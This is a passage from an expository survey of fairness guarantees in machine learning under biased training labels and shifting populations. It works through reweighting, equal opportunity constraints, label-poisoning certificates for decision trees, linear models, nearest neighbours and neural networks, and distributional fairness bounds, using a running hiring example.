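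This method can fail when two biases cancel out in the overall share of positive labels. Suppose 1,000 minority applicants include 250 suitable ones, all of whom h\* identifies. Two thirds of the negative records go missing, and half of the positive labels turn negative. The data then contain 125 positive labels among 500 records, which is still one quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But the 250 people h\* invites now have 125 positive and 125 negative labels. If slightly more than half of the positive labels turn negative (ν > 1/2), the learner rejects these people even after reweighting. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers h\*.

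| Method | Positive records missing | Positive labels flipped | Both, with negative records possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers h\* under the conditions | Recovers h\* under the conditions | Recovers h\* under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers h\* under the conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers h\* | Recovers h\* | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Recovers h\* under its own conditions | Can fail |

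### How much data recovery takes

The theorem assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the theorem on synthetic records. They deleted positive records from a minority group that made up 20 percent of the data, trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under an equalized odds constraint, and compared its decisions with those of the best classifier.

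| Training records | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90 percent of the minority's positive records deleted, the classifier agreed with the best classifier on only about 64 percent of minority cases. A dataset of that size contains about 60 minority records. About 30 of these are positive before the deletion and three afterwards, which is too few to estimate a true positive rate reliably. Even with 3,000 records, training without the constraint came closer to the best classifier than training with it when at most 20 percent of the positive records were missing.

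The test was demanding because Akpinar and colleagues set η to 0.4, so even the best classifier was wrong in 40 percent of cases. Recovery probably takes less data when features predict the label better. But most classifiers used in practice have far more than seven parameters, so they need more data.

### The same labels under a malicious adversary

If the firm doesn't know about the pattern and an audit finds that 6.25 percent of its labels are wrong, it might choose a certificate against the malicious adversary with α = 0.0625. As with the original hiring file, this certificate wouldn't cover the firm's data.

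A malicious adversary may change only the records that a coin picks, so on average at least a share 1 − α of the suitable minority applicants keep their positive labels. At α = 0.0625, that is about 2,344 of 2,500. The file has only 1,250 positive labels in the minority. To produce it, the adversary would need the coin to pick at least 1,250 of the 2,500 suitable applicants, which has a probability below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰.

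The same argument works for any ν. The bias leaves a share 1 − ν of the group's positive labels in place, while the malicious adversary has to leave at least 1 − α. It can therefore reproduce the bias only if

α ≥ ν.

Here ν is 0.5, and the model requires α below 0.5, so no certificate against the malicious adversary covers this bias for any allowed α. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) gives another way to see this. It proves that malicious noise is equivalent to additive noise, in which the adversary adds records to a clean sample. The adversary can add enough records to outnumber the minority's positive labels, but it can't remove those labels.

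The required rate depends on how often the bias changes labels within the affected group, so an audit of the whole file understates it. If the recruiters had mislabelled only 10 percent of the suitable minority applicants, 1.25 percent of all labels would be wrong, but the firm would need a certificate at α = 10 percent, eight times the audit's figure. With these proportions, Konstantinov and Lampert's bound on the equal opportunity gap guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.6 percent, so it cannot provide that certificate.

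Missing records lead to almost the same result. If half of the suitable minority applicants were missing from the file, the rest would make up a slightly larger share of the smaller file, and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.467. The malicious model barely covers that rate, and at that rate the adversary can force a worst-case error rate of 88 percent, so no useful guarantee is left.

A nasty adversary, who chooses which records to change, can produce the firm's file at a rate of about 6.25 percent. The number of wrong labels in the example follows a binomial distribution, as Blanc and colleagues' definition requires. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) states that an adversary who may replace a fraction α of the records can imitate data from any distribution within total variation distance α of the clean one. The biased distribution is at a distance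 of 0.0625 from the clean one.

Konstantinov and Lampert prove their guarantee only for the malicious adversary, so it does not cover selective label bias. They chose this adversary over the nasty one because it was already enough for their impossibility results.

### An exact result or a general one

A guarantee against the nasty adversary covers the firm's labels but is weak. At α = 0.0625, plain error minimisation may return a classifier whose error rate is up to 2α, or 12.5 percentage points, above that of the best rule. The best rule has an error rate of 10 percent, so the guarantee permits up to 22.5 percent. The classifier that rejects the entire minority meets this guarantee, with an error rate of 20 percent.

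Fairness certificates don't help here either. In the example, suitable minority applicants make up 12.5 percent of the population, so Celis and colleagues' bound on equal opportunity is vacuous at rates above 1.25 percent.

Blum and Stangl's theorem gives the best classifier, with no loss of accuracy or fairness, but it assumes equal base rates, equal noise in both groups and errors unrelated to features. The worst-case guarantees need none of these assumptions. Konstantinov and Lampert object that specific noise assumptions don't cover all the problems real data can have, many of which are unknown.

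The firm also cannot check the assumption of equal base rates from its file, because the file would look the same if only a quarter of minority applicants were suitable and every label were correct. In that case, the most accurate rule would reject the whole minority, but the constrained learner would still return h\*. The error rate of h\* would be 15 percent, compared with 13.75 percent for the most accurate rule, so wrongly assuming equal base rates would reduce accuracy only slightly here. But the firm needs other evidence to decide which of the two situations it is in. Blum and Stangl mention offences that different groups commit at similar rates although their arrest rates differ greatly. In such a case, outside evidence could support the assumption.

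### Where recovery breaks down

The original hiring file, in which recruiters rejected all 120 suitable applicants from one college, violates the assumption that errors are unrelated to features. Suppose the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule and a second rule that differs only in rejecting everyone from that college. Judged by the file's labels, both rules appear to invite every suitable person in both groups, so both satisfy the constraint. The learner picks the second rule because it matches every label, but that rule's true equal opportunity gap is 30 points.

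If the recruiters had spread the same 120 errors at random over the 400 suitable minority applicants, even plain training would have found the perfect rule, given enough data. So recovery depends on whether the learner can predict the errors from the features, as well as on how many errors there are and which group they affect. If it can predict them, it will learn them as if they were part of the task.

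Unequal base rates can prevent recovery even when every label is correct. Suppose η is 0.1 and h\* invites half of the majority but only a quarter of the minority. It then invites 90 percent of the suitable people in the majority and 75 percent in the minority, and the constraint rules it out because these rates differ. Akpinar and colleagues varied the majority's base rate with 40 percent of the minority's positive records missing. Their constrained classifier recovered the best classifier when the base rates were equal, but generally did not when they differed.

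Sharma and Deshpande relax other parts of the model. In one of their theorems, the noise can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit δ < 1/2 and both groups keep the same base rate. The same two conditions, with δ in place of η, are then enough for recovery. However, the theorem also requires h\* to satisfy equal opportunity on clean data. Sharma and Deshpande treat this as a consequence of their other assumptions, but it isn't. For example, h\* could invite half of each group, always be right about the majority and be wrong about a random 10 percent of the minority. Half of each group would then be suitable, but h\* would invite 100 percent of suitable majority applicants and only 90 percent of suitable minority applicants.

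Another extension removes the restriction on noise by letting a classifier abstain, for instance by passing a case to a human reviewer. If abstaining counts as 0.1 of an error, the best such classifier decides only when a person's probability of being suitable is at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the two conditions hold with δ = 0.1, the constrained learner makes the same decisions on those cases. The theorem does not cover the uncertain cases in between, which may be the majority.

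For an arbitrary hypothesis class, Sharma and Deshpande instead require h\* to be robust, meaning it remains the most accurate classifier after any small change of a certain form to people's probabilities of being suitable. They measure the size of the permitted changes by ε. With flipped labels alone, their conditions reduce to ε ≥ rν, and rν is 0.125 in the example. The best rule in the example easily meets this condition because its applicants have probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1, far from the boundary at one half, but a rule with many applicants near that boundary might not meet it.

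Errors in both directions cause a different problem. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider two groups with identical populations, one with correct labels and one in which every label flips with the same probability. Suppose this probability is 30 percent, half of each group is suitable, and a rule invites 90 percent of suitable and 10 percent of unsuitable people. Among people with a positive label in the noisy group, only 70 percent are suitable, so the rule's measured true positive rate there is

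0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%,

compared with 90 percent in the other group. If the classifier can't use group membership, it has the same true rates in both groups. The only way to make the measured rates equal is then to invite suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes the classifier useless.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on the Adult dataset. They flipped 30 percent of the women's labels at random and left the men's intact. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy for both groups, from 91.6 to 88.3 percent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 percent for men, even though the men's labels were correct. Among men whose true label was negative, the share with a positive decision rose from 47 to 84 percent.

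### Stating the bias explicitly

If the flip rates are known, a learner can correct its error count directly and doesn't need equal base rates. Wang and colleagues adapt an existing correction to rates that differ by group. In the example with ν = 0.5, it assigns these costs to decisions about minority applicants:

| | Invite | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled suitable | −1 | 2 |
| Labelled unsuitable | 1 | 0 |

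Among the minority applicants whom h\* invites, 1,125 have a positive label and 1,375 a negative one. The corrected error count is 1,375 − 1,125 = 250 for inviting them all and 2 × 1,125 = 2,250 for rejecting them all. These are the true error counts, and with enough data the correction gives the right total for every classifier. It works for label errors in both directions, provided that a group's two flip rates add up to less than 1. But it still assumes that label errors are unrelated to features within each group and true label.

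A second method needs only the sum of a group's two flip rates. It takes a classifier's measured error rate and subtracts the error rate that would result from pairing its decisions with the labels of other, randomly chosen people. For the minority in the example, h\* has a measured error rate of 30 percent, and random pairing would give 50 percent, so its score is −20 points. Rejecting everybody gives 25 percent in both cases, so its score is zero. The learner therefore selects h\*, which has the lower score, although it makes more errors on the file.

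Wang and colleagues' correction of the fairness constraint is less reliable. Their formula for the true positive rate assumes that, once the recorded label is known, a decision no longer depends on the true label, which is generally false when flips are unrelated to features. In the example, h\* invites 90 percent of suitable minority applicants, and the rate measured in the file is already correct. The formula would change it to 63 percent, so a learner using the corrected constraint would discard h\*. Sharma and Deshpande give the correct relation, in which the measured rate is a mixture of the true rates for suitable and unsuitable people, as in the calculation of 66 percent above.

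The more recent *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets users describe the bias themselves in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules hold with stated probabilities. The user writes a short program that turns true labels into recorded ones, and a neural network learns to predict the true label. During training, the program converts the network's prediction into a prediction of the recorded label, which the method compares with the actual recorded label in the training data.

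For the firm, the program would need only the rule that a suitable minority applicant has a negative label with probability 0.5. If the network gives a minority applicant a 90 percent chance of being suitable, the program predicts a positive label with probability 45 percent. This matches the file, where 1,125 of the 2,500 minority applicants whom h\* invites have a positive label. After training, the firm removes the program and uses the network's own predictions. A user can also add rules for features that are biased measurements, such as days worked as a measure of job stability, which disadvantages women who took maternity leave.

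On synthetic data, this method performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on unbiased labels when the program contained the right probabilities. It also tolerated small errors in those probabilities fairly well. When the true flip rate was 0.3, accuracy was highest with the program set to 0.3 and fell only slightly for nearby values.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used records of 856 students with both exam results and biased human predictions. In an earlier study, researchers had influenced the predictors to underrate male students. The method predicted the real results better than the other bias corrections tested, though not as well as training on the real results. The other corrections seemed better when judged by the biased labels. Simplified programs, such as one that ruled out errors in students' favour, did better than the full one, possibly because only 149 students had failed,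 which made the rate of such errors hard to estimate.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and many of the original labels were wrong. The method achieved part of the improvement gained by training on cleaned labels. It did much better with a program that linked the mistakes to three other attributes at once, including smiling and blurred images, than with a program that used only one of them.

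The flip rates must come from outside the biased file. If 45 percent of similar minority applicants have a positive label, the share who are suitable could be 90 percent with ν = 0.5, 60 percent with ν = 0.25, or 45 percent with no bias. Several combinations of flip rates and classifier would fit the data equally well, so Adriaensen and colleagues don't let the network learn both together. Blum and Stangl's reweighting infers the rate by assuming equal base rates. Without that assumption, the firm needs verified labels. To estimate ν within 10 percentage points, it would have to check about 96 suitable minority applicants, and finding that many would require verifying about 770 applications chosen at random. Even with a correct estimate of ν, the firm couldn't tell whether the errors fell at random or all on applicants from one college unless it also compared the verified errors with the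 applicants' features.

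## Certifying single decisions of decision trees against biased data

A firm that suspects bias in its labels, but can't say which ones are wrong, can still ask whether its decision about one applicant depends on them. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, built a tool to check this for decision trees, which classify people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The user describes the suspected bias, and the tool tries to prove that one person would get the same decision if the tree were trained on any file that fits the description. The proof concerns a single file, learner and person, so it involves no clean distribution and no sampling error.

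### Describing the bias

The user can combine three kinds of bias:

- Up to m records are missing from the file.
- Up to l labels are wrong.
- Up to k records are fake.

Each kind can be limited to one group or one label. The firm could state, for example, that up to 120 of the minority applicants labelled unsuitable were in fact suitable. The description defines a set of datasets, any of which might be the unbiased version of the file.

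Nobody can train a tree on every possible dataset. If a file covers 1,000 women and up to 1 percent of their labels are wrong, there are more than 10²³ possible datasets. At a million trees a second, training on all of them would take about eight billion years. If records are missing and a feature can take any numerical value, the number of possible datasets is infinite.

### One wrongful rejection

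Meyer and colleagues illustrate their method with nine job applicants and their test scores. The employer rejected all four applicants who scored 3 or less. Of the five who scored higher, it accepted four and rejected one, a Black applicant with a score of 8. A decision tree with one question splits the applicants at a score of 3 and accepts anyone above that, because the proportion of positive labels in that group is 0.8.

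Suppose the user suspects that the employer wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant. The file contains two rejected Black applicants, with scores of 1 and 8, so there are three possible datasets: the original file and the two versions with one of those labels corrected. Above a score of 3, the proportion of positive labels is either 4 in 5 or 5 in 5, which the tool represents as the interval [0.8, 1]. A new applicant with a score of 7 belongs to this branch. The whole interval is above one half, so the tree accepts this applicant whichever dataset is correct.

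The same calculation works for larger branches and other biases. In a branch with 80 positive labels among 100 records, a budget of five gives these intervals:

| Suspected bias | Proportion of positive labels |
|---|---|
| Five missing records | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Five fake records | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Five wrong labels | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Different labels could also lead the learner to choose a different question. The learner gives each question a score, which is lower when the question better separates positive from negative labels. For each branch, it multiplies the number of records by 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of positive labels, and adds up the results. In the file, the split at 3 scores 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. The tool computes an interval for each question's score and keeps every question whose interval starts at or below the smallest upper end of any interval. It then checks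 the person's branch under each question it kept. For trees with several levels, it repeats the procedure in each branch.

The certificate is:

*For every training file, every bias description and every person, if the tool finds only one possible decision, then the decision-tree learner gives the person that decision on every dataset that the description allows.*

### Why a failed proof is inconclusive

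The tool's intervals contain every value that could occur, but also some that could not. In the example, only one label can be wrong, but the tool allows for a wrong label in both branches at once. Its formulas give the split at 3 a score between 0 and 4, whereas the true score is 0, 1.6 or 3.1, depending on the dataset. With intervals this wide, the tool may keep questions that the learner would never choose. When it finds two possible decisions, the bias might change the outcome, or the intervals might just be too wide.

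The problem grows with the depth of the tree. If 0.1 percent of all labels may be wrong and the first question divides the records in half, the tool has to allow for 0.2 percent in either half.

### How much bias the proofs tolerate

Meyer and colleagues tested the tool on COMPAS (4,629 training records), Adult (32,561) and a smaller drug-use dataset. The table gives the percentage of test decisions the tool certified when the suspected bias affected a given share of the training records. In the rows for one group, only the labels of Black people recorded as reoffending (COMPAS) or of women recorded as having low incomes (Adult) could be wrong.

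| Suspected bias | Dataset | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | COMPAS | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| Missing records | Adult | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | Out of memory |
| Wrong labels, anyone | COMPAS | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Wrong labels, anyone | Adult | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
| Wrong labels, one group | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Wrong labels, one group | Adult | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 25.8 |

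On COMPAS, 0.4 percent is about 18 labels, a very small allowance for error when the labels record arrests rather than offences. Even so, the tool certified only half of the decisions when the group affected by the errors was specified, and a fifth when it was not.

These trees were also very simple. The COMPAS tree had one level and was 64 percent accurate, and the Adult tree had two levels and was 83 percent accurate. With three levels instead of one, the certified share on COMPAS at 0.2 percent wrong labels fell from 47.8 to 23.9 percent. On the drug data at 0.1 percent, it fell from 94.5 to 8.5 percent. Allowing for more wrong labels also takes far more computing. For one person in Adult, the proof took 0.6 seconds at 0.1 percent wrong labels, but almost an hour and a half and 60 gigabytes of memory at 0.6 percent.

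### Unequal certification rates

The tool certified decisions about some groups much more often than decisions about others. On COMPAS, when up to 0.4 percent of labels could be wrong, no matter whose they were, it certified 50.4 percent of decisions about White women, 38.8 percent of those about White men and none of those about Black people. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the tree's question separates the labels of White women better than those of Black people.

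They looked for actual counterexamples to check whether the difference came only from loose intervals. For 100 people, they changed 3 percent of the labels at random, retrained the tree and repeated this 10,000 times. At least one of these datasets reversed the decision for 50 percent of the Black women, 37 percent of the Black men, 29 percent of the White women and 27 percent of the White men. So the data do seem to make decisions about Black people more fragile. But when 0.5 percent of labels could be wrong, the tool certified 9.3 percent of decisions and the search found counterexamples for 4 percent, which left about 87 percent undecided.

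The results also depend on how the suspected bias is described. If the police arrested too many Black people, some Black people's positive labels are wrong. Under this assumption, the tool certified about half of the decisions in every group at 0.4 percent, but from 1.1 percent upwards it certified 32.9 percent of decisions about White people and none about Black people. If the police instead arrested too few White people, some White people's negative labels are wrong. The racial differences then almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate. Both descriptions could explain the same difference in arrest rates, and the file can't be used to tell which one is right.

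### What a certified decision means

The certificate allows for any labels within the budget to be wrong, so it covers selective bias, including the hiring file that lies outside the malicious adversary's reach. The file with correct labels is among the datasets the certificate must cover. If a tree trained on that file would invite an applicant from the distrusted college, but the tree trained on the firm's file rejects her, the tool will not certify her rejection because no valid proof exists. But the firm would need a budget of 1.2 percent, and at 1 percent the tool certified only about a quarter of decisions on COMPAS and Adult, even with the errors limited to one group.

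A certified decision can still be wrong or unfair. A learner that ignored its data and rejected every minority applicant would satisfy the certificate for every person and every bias, although its equal opportunity gap could be 100 points. Meyer and colleagues warn that their tool may certify that a tree always gives someone the wrong label. They add that a proof is only as reliable as the user's description of the bias.

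Certified decisions limit how much the bias can affect a demographic parity gap. If the tool certifies 97 percent of the decisions in each of two groups, the bias can change each group's rate of positive decisions by at most 3 points. The gap among these people is then within 6 points of the gap that the same learner would produce from unbiased data, which can itself be large. For COMPAS at 0.4 percent, with no restriction on whose labels are wrong, the tool certified no decisions about Black people, so the certificates give no useful limit.

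### Linear models and dataset multiplicity

In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) named the underlying problem "dataset multiplicity". Several datasets are plausible versions of the facts, and models trained on them may treat the same person differently. For linear models trained on data with wrong labels, they found a method that determines exactly whether a decision is robust, so a failed proof means that some plausible dataset would change the decision.

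A model fitted by linear regression gives a person the score

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

where each label y is 1 or −1 and the decision is positive if the score is above zero. The weights z depend on the features of the person and of the training records, but not on the labels. Changing one label therefore moves the score by twice the size of its weight, whatever the other labels are. To find the worst case, the method changes the labels that lower a positive score most, or raise a negative one most. If a person's score is 0.25 and the three most influential labels would lower it by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, two wrong labels can't reverse the decision, but three can.

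The researchers applied this to home loan decisions and to predictions of whether Wisconsin residents earn more than $50,000. The table gives the percentage of test decisions that no permitted set of wrong labels could reverse.

| Labels that may be wrong | Home loans | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9 | 91.1 |
| 0.5% | 79.4 | 67.8 |
| 1% | 61.3 | 50.7 |
| 2% | 33.7 | 23.3 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

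At 1 percent, then, each of the other 38.7 percent of loan decisions has some set of wrong labels that would reverse it. Limiting the errors to one group makes more predictions safe, but sometimes only because the group is small. No prediction was safe when 12 percent of the income labels could be wrong, but more than 95 percent were safe when only Black people's negative labels could be wrong, because Black people made up less than 2 percent of the records. In all of the five states except Wisconsin, predictions about men were safe more often than those about women, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

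*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) extends the approach to linear models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in most modern machine learning. It uses one geometric shape to enclose all the models that an uncertain dataset could produce, and this shape again includes some models that the dataset could not produce.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a person the most common label among the K most similar training records. Wrong labels don't change which records are similar, but they can change K, because the learner chooses the K that makes the fewest errors on held-out labels. In *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Li, Wang and Wang (2023) therefore work out every K the learner might choose and check the vote for each. Each wrong label can move one vote from the leading label to its rival, so a decision is safe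 from n wrong labels if the lead is more than 2n votes.

With an error budget of 10 wrong labels among 10,500 COMPAS records, Li and colleagues' tool certified 95.0 percent of decisions. With a budget of 50 wrong labels in Adult, it certified 76.2 percent. Both budgets are only about 0.1 percent of the labels. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, the tool certified 48.0 percent at a budget of 1 percent. On a student dataset small enough that Li and colleagues could try every possible single error, they found that 70.8 percent of decisions were safe, while the tool certified 60.0 percent.

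Their tool can also check individual fairness, which here means that changing only a protected attribute, such as race, doesn't change the decision. On COMPAS, 62.4 percent of decisions passed both this test for race and the test for wrong labels. When numerical features could also vary by 1 percent of their range, 56.4 percent passed. With race and gender both protected, the tool certified every decision about White women, but only 52 to 62 percent in the other groups. Li and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how few White women are in the data. These women's nearest neighbours are far away, so small changes to a person's features rarely change which neighbours are nearest.

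### Neural networks

Proofs for neural networks are harder because the effect of a label on the trained network has no simple formula. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gave the first exact certificate, using the fact that a very wide network behaves like a simpler model based on similarities between records. The method works only for small datasets. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made certification much faster by restricting how closely the model may fit its training data. If the restriction is strong enough, every record gets the same weight whatever its label, and a person's score is the sum of each record's label multiplied by its similarity to that person. As with linear models, changing the most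 influential labels first then produces the worst case.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some correct classifications with 1,000 wrong labels, or 2 percent of the training data. An earlier method certified none beyond 500. Their certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they did not test it on data about people. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports results at 5 and 10 percent wrong labels for networks that classify linked records. However, its comparison with the method of Sabanayagam and colleagues uses a setting where that method can handle only 20 to 40 labels, so 10 percent means at most four wrong labels.

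*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) looks for evidence that a decision is not robust to changes in the training labels. Its tool takes an ordinary neural network trained on data about people, changes a few influential labels, retrains the network and checks whether the decision about one person changes. By changing at most 0.1 percent of the labels, it reversed the decision for 22 percent of the people tested on Adult and 13.5 percent on COMPAS. On the credit data, changing a single label reversed the decision for 38 of 182 people. These figures are minimums, since the search may miss a dataset that would reverse a decision.

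### From possible to probable reversals

A worst-case test treats a decision as unsafe even if only one dataset in 10²³ would reverse it. Meyer and colleagues therefore suggested measuring what proportion of plausible datasets would change a decision. They expected this to be more fruitful than exact proofs for complex models. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with clinical data. They generate plausible versions of the correct labels, train a model on each, and estimate how likely a mistake is for each patient. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) considers datasets that differ because labels are partly a matter of chance. For example, a borrower who repaid a loan might have defaulted if the chance of repayment was only 70 percent.

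Such estimates depend on how much the training data vary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared several ways of training 10,000 models on synthetic data and found that reusing one training sample greatly understated how much individual predictions differ. The estimates also depend on which errors the user considers plausible. If the hiring firm assumed that recruiters made mistakes at random, almost none of its simulated datasets would correct all 120 labels from the distrusted college, so the rejections of that college's applicants could look safe.

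## Guarantees for a population that differs from the training data

A classifier trained on correct records can still become unfair if the people it judges later differ from those it learned from. A distributional certificate is a proven bound for a trained classifier that holds even if an adversary chooses the new population, as long as that population is within a set distance of the original. This distance, called the radius, plays the same role as the corruption rate did for training records. Certificates differ in how they measure distance, which changes they allow, and whether they bound errors or gaps between groups.

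### Measuring the distance between populations

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. If the same categories have shares p₁, p₂, … in one population and q₁, q₂, … in the other, the distance ρ is given by

ρ² = 1 − (√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

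In the original hiring example, 10 percent of the applications come from the minority. If that share rises to 20 percent next year and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.10.

Kang and colleagues ask how high a classifier's error rate can get in a nearby population where the groups have the same share of positive labels, called equal base rates. They chose such populations because training data often reflect unfair conditions, and a classifier that has learned those conditions should perform badly where they are absent. Equal base rates also allow a classifier to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

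Their method divides the population by group and label. In the simpler of their two settings, which they call sensitive shifting, the adversary can change the sizes of these subpopulations but not the people within them. The classifier's error rate in each subpopulation then stays fixed, and the adversary can only give more weight to the subpopulations where it errs most. The certificate is:

*For every classifier, every training population and every radius ρ, if the classifier's error rate in each subpopulation is known, then its error rate is at most the solution of the optimisation problem below in every population that has equal base rates, lies within Hellinger distance ρ of the training population and differs from it only in the sizes of the subpopulations.*

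Let k be the minority's share of the new population and r the share of suitable people in each group. The four subpopulations then have shares kr, k(1 − r), (1 − k)r and (1 − k)(1 − r). The problem is to choose the k and r that maximize the average error rate while keeping the distance within ρ. Kang and colleagues prove that this problem is convex, so standard software finds the exact maximum. The calculation uses only the classifier's four error rates, so it works equally well for a scoring rule and a large neural network.

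For the firm's classifier, judged by the true labels, a radius of 0.1 gives:

| Subpopulation | Error rate | Share in the original population | Share in the worst population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, suitable | 30% | 4% | 10.1% |
| Minority, unsuitable | 10% | 6% | 8.6% |
| Majority, suitable | 10% | 45% | 43.9% |
| Majority, unsuitable | 10% | 45% | 37.4% |

The error rate rises from 10.8 to 12.0 percent. No certificate would exist at a radius below 0.021, because no population with equal base rates is that close to one in which 40 percent of the minority and 50 percent of the majority are suitable.

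In the second setting, general shifting, the people within each subpopulation can change too, so the adversary has many more populations to choose from. Without the requirement of equal base rates, some population at distance 0.1 could raise the firm's error rate to 21 percent by including more of the kinds of people the classifier misclassifies. Kang and colleagues bound the error in each subpopulation using the mean and variance of its losses, divide the possible values of k and r into a grid, and solve a convex problem for each cell. The resulting bound is valid but not necessarily the lowest possible.

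They tested both versions with small neural networks on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. For each test, they generated 30,000 populations with equal base rates and compared the classifier's errors with the certificate. Under sensitive shifting, the worst generated populations usually came close to the bound. Under general shifting, the bound was looser but still informative, and limiting how unequal the groups' sizes could become tightened it.

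### Low error and a large gap

A low bound on the error rate still allows a large gap between groups. Under sensitive shifting, the firm's classifier keeps its equal opportunity gap of 20 points in every population the certificate covers, yet the certificate at radius 0.1 bounds its error rate at only 12.0 percent. Conversely, a classifier that misclassifies 30 percent of every subpopulation would have a bound of 30 percent but no gap between groups in a population with equal base rates.

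Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate in every subpopulation is at most ε, then on a population with equal base rates the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps are also at most ε. But the result requires a bound for each subpopulation, and their optimisation bounds the average. The highest of the firm's four error rates is 30 percent, so the result guarantees only that the gaps are at most 30 percentage points. Kang and colleagues warn that users could misread the certificate as a guarantee of fairness in some other sense.

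### How far the gap can grow

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound the gap itself under two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the mix of people in each group changes, but people with the same features and group remain equally likely to be suitable. For each group g, let β_g be the rate of positive decisions in the original population, and let ω_g(x) be how many times more common the features x are in the new population than in the original. Then

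new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √(β_g(1 − β_g) Var(ω_g)),

where the gap is the demographic parity gap and Var is the variance over the original population. Suppose half of the applicants in each group belong to types that become 20 percent more common, and the other half to types that become 20 percent less common. The square root of the variance is then 0.2. With invitation rates of 34 and 50 percent, the firm's gap could grow from 16 to at most 35.5 points. It would reach 32.8 points if the invited minority applicants all belonged to the shrinking types and the invited majority applicants to the growing ones.

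Label shift, despite its name, doesn't involve wrong labels. The share of suitable people in each group changes, while suitable people keep the same mix of features, and so do unsuitable people. A fixed classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates, so its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps stay the same. The demographic parity gap can grow by at most the sum, over both groups, of

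(change in the share of suitable people) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|.

If the share of suitable people changes by 5 points in each group, the firm's gap can grow from 16 to 23 points. This happens when the share falls in the minority, adding 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 points, and rises in the majority, adding 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 points. If both shares rise, the gap grows only to 17 points. The formula also implies that the gap can change more when the classifier is more accurate, because an accurate classifier's acceptance rates rise and fall with the share of suitable people, while a random classifier's do not.

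When both shifts occur, adding the two bounds may give a bound that is too low. Suppose a covariate shift first raises the difference between the minority's true and false positive rates from 0.6 to 0.9. A 5-point change in the minority's suitability rate then moves its invitation rate by 4.5 points instead of 3. To use the label-shift bound, the firm would need the true and false positive rates in the intermediate population, which it never observes. The firm can avoid this problem for demographic parity because the first inequality doesn't depend on labels. That inequality still holds after both shifts if Var(ω_g) compares the original population directly with the final one, but the firm has to know that variance or an upper bound on it.

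A more recent certificate limits several kinds of gap, including equal opportunity, when people's features change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. Their simplest version limits the movement of each person:

*For every classifier that does not use the group, under mild conditions on the classifier and the distribution of features, and for every population obtained by moving each person's features by at most δ without changing anyone's group or label, the gap is at most the original gap plus the share of all people within δ of the decision boundary, divided by the share of the smaller of the two sets of people compared.*

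Dividing by a group's share of the population makes small groups hard to protect, as it did for corrupted training records. If 1 percent of the firm's applicants are that close to the boundary, the bound on the demographic parity gap rises by 10 points and the bound on the equal opportunity gap rises by 25 points. The second increase is larger because suitable minority applicants make up only 4 percent of the population.

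### Tests across the United States

Census records can show how a classifier performs in a new state because people in every state answered the same questions. *Retiring Adult* found that moving an income classifier from one state to another had unpredictable effects on both accuracy and the equal opportunity gap. It also found that fairness measures changed less over time than accuracy did. Training on data from more places doesn't always narrow the gaps between groups. In *Context matters for fairness* (2022), some models trained on a single state had typical error-rate gaps between racial groups comparable to those of a model trained on the whole country.

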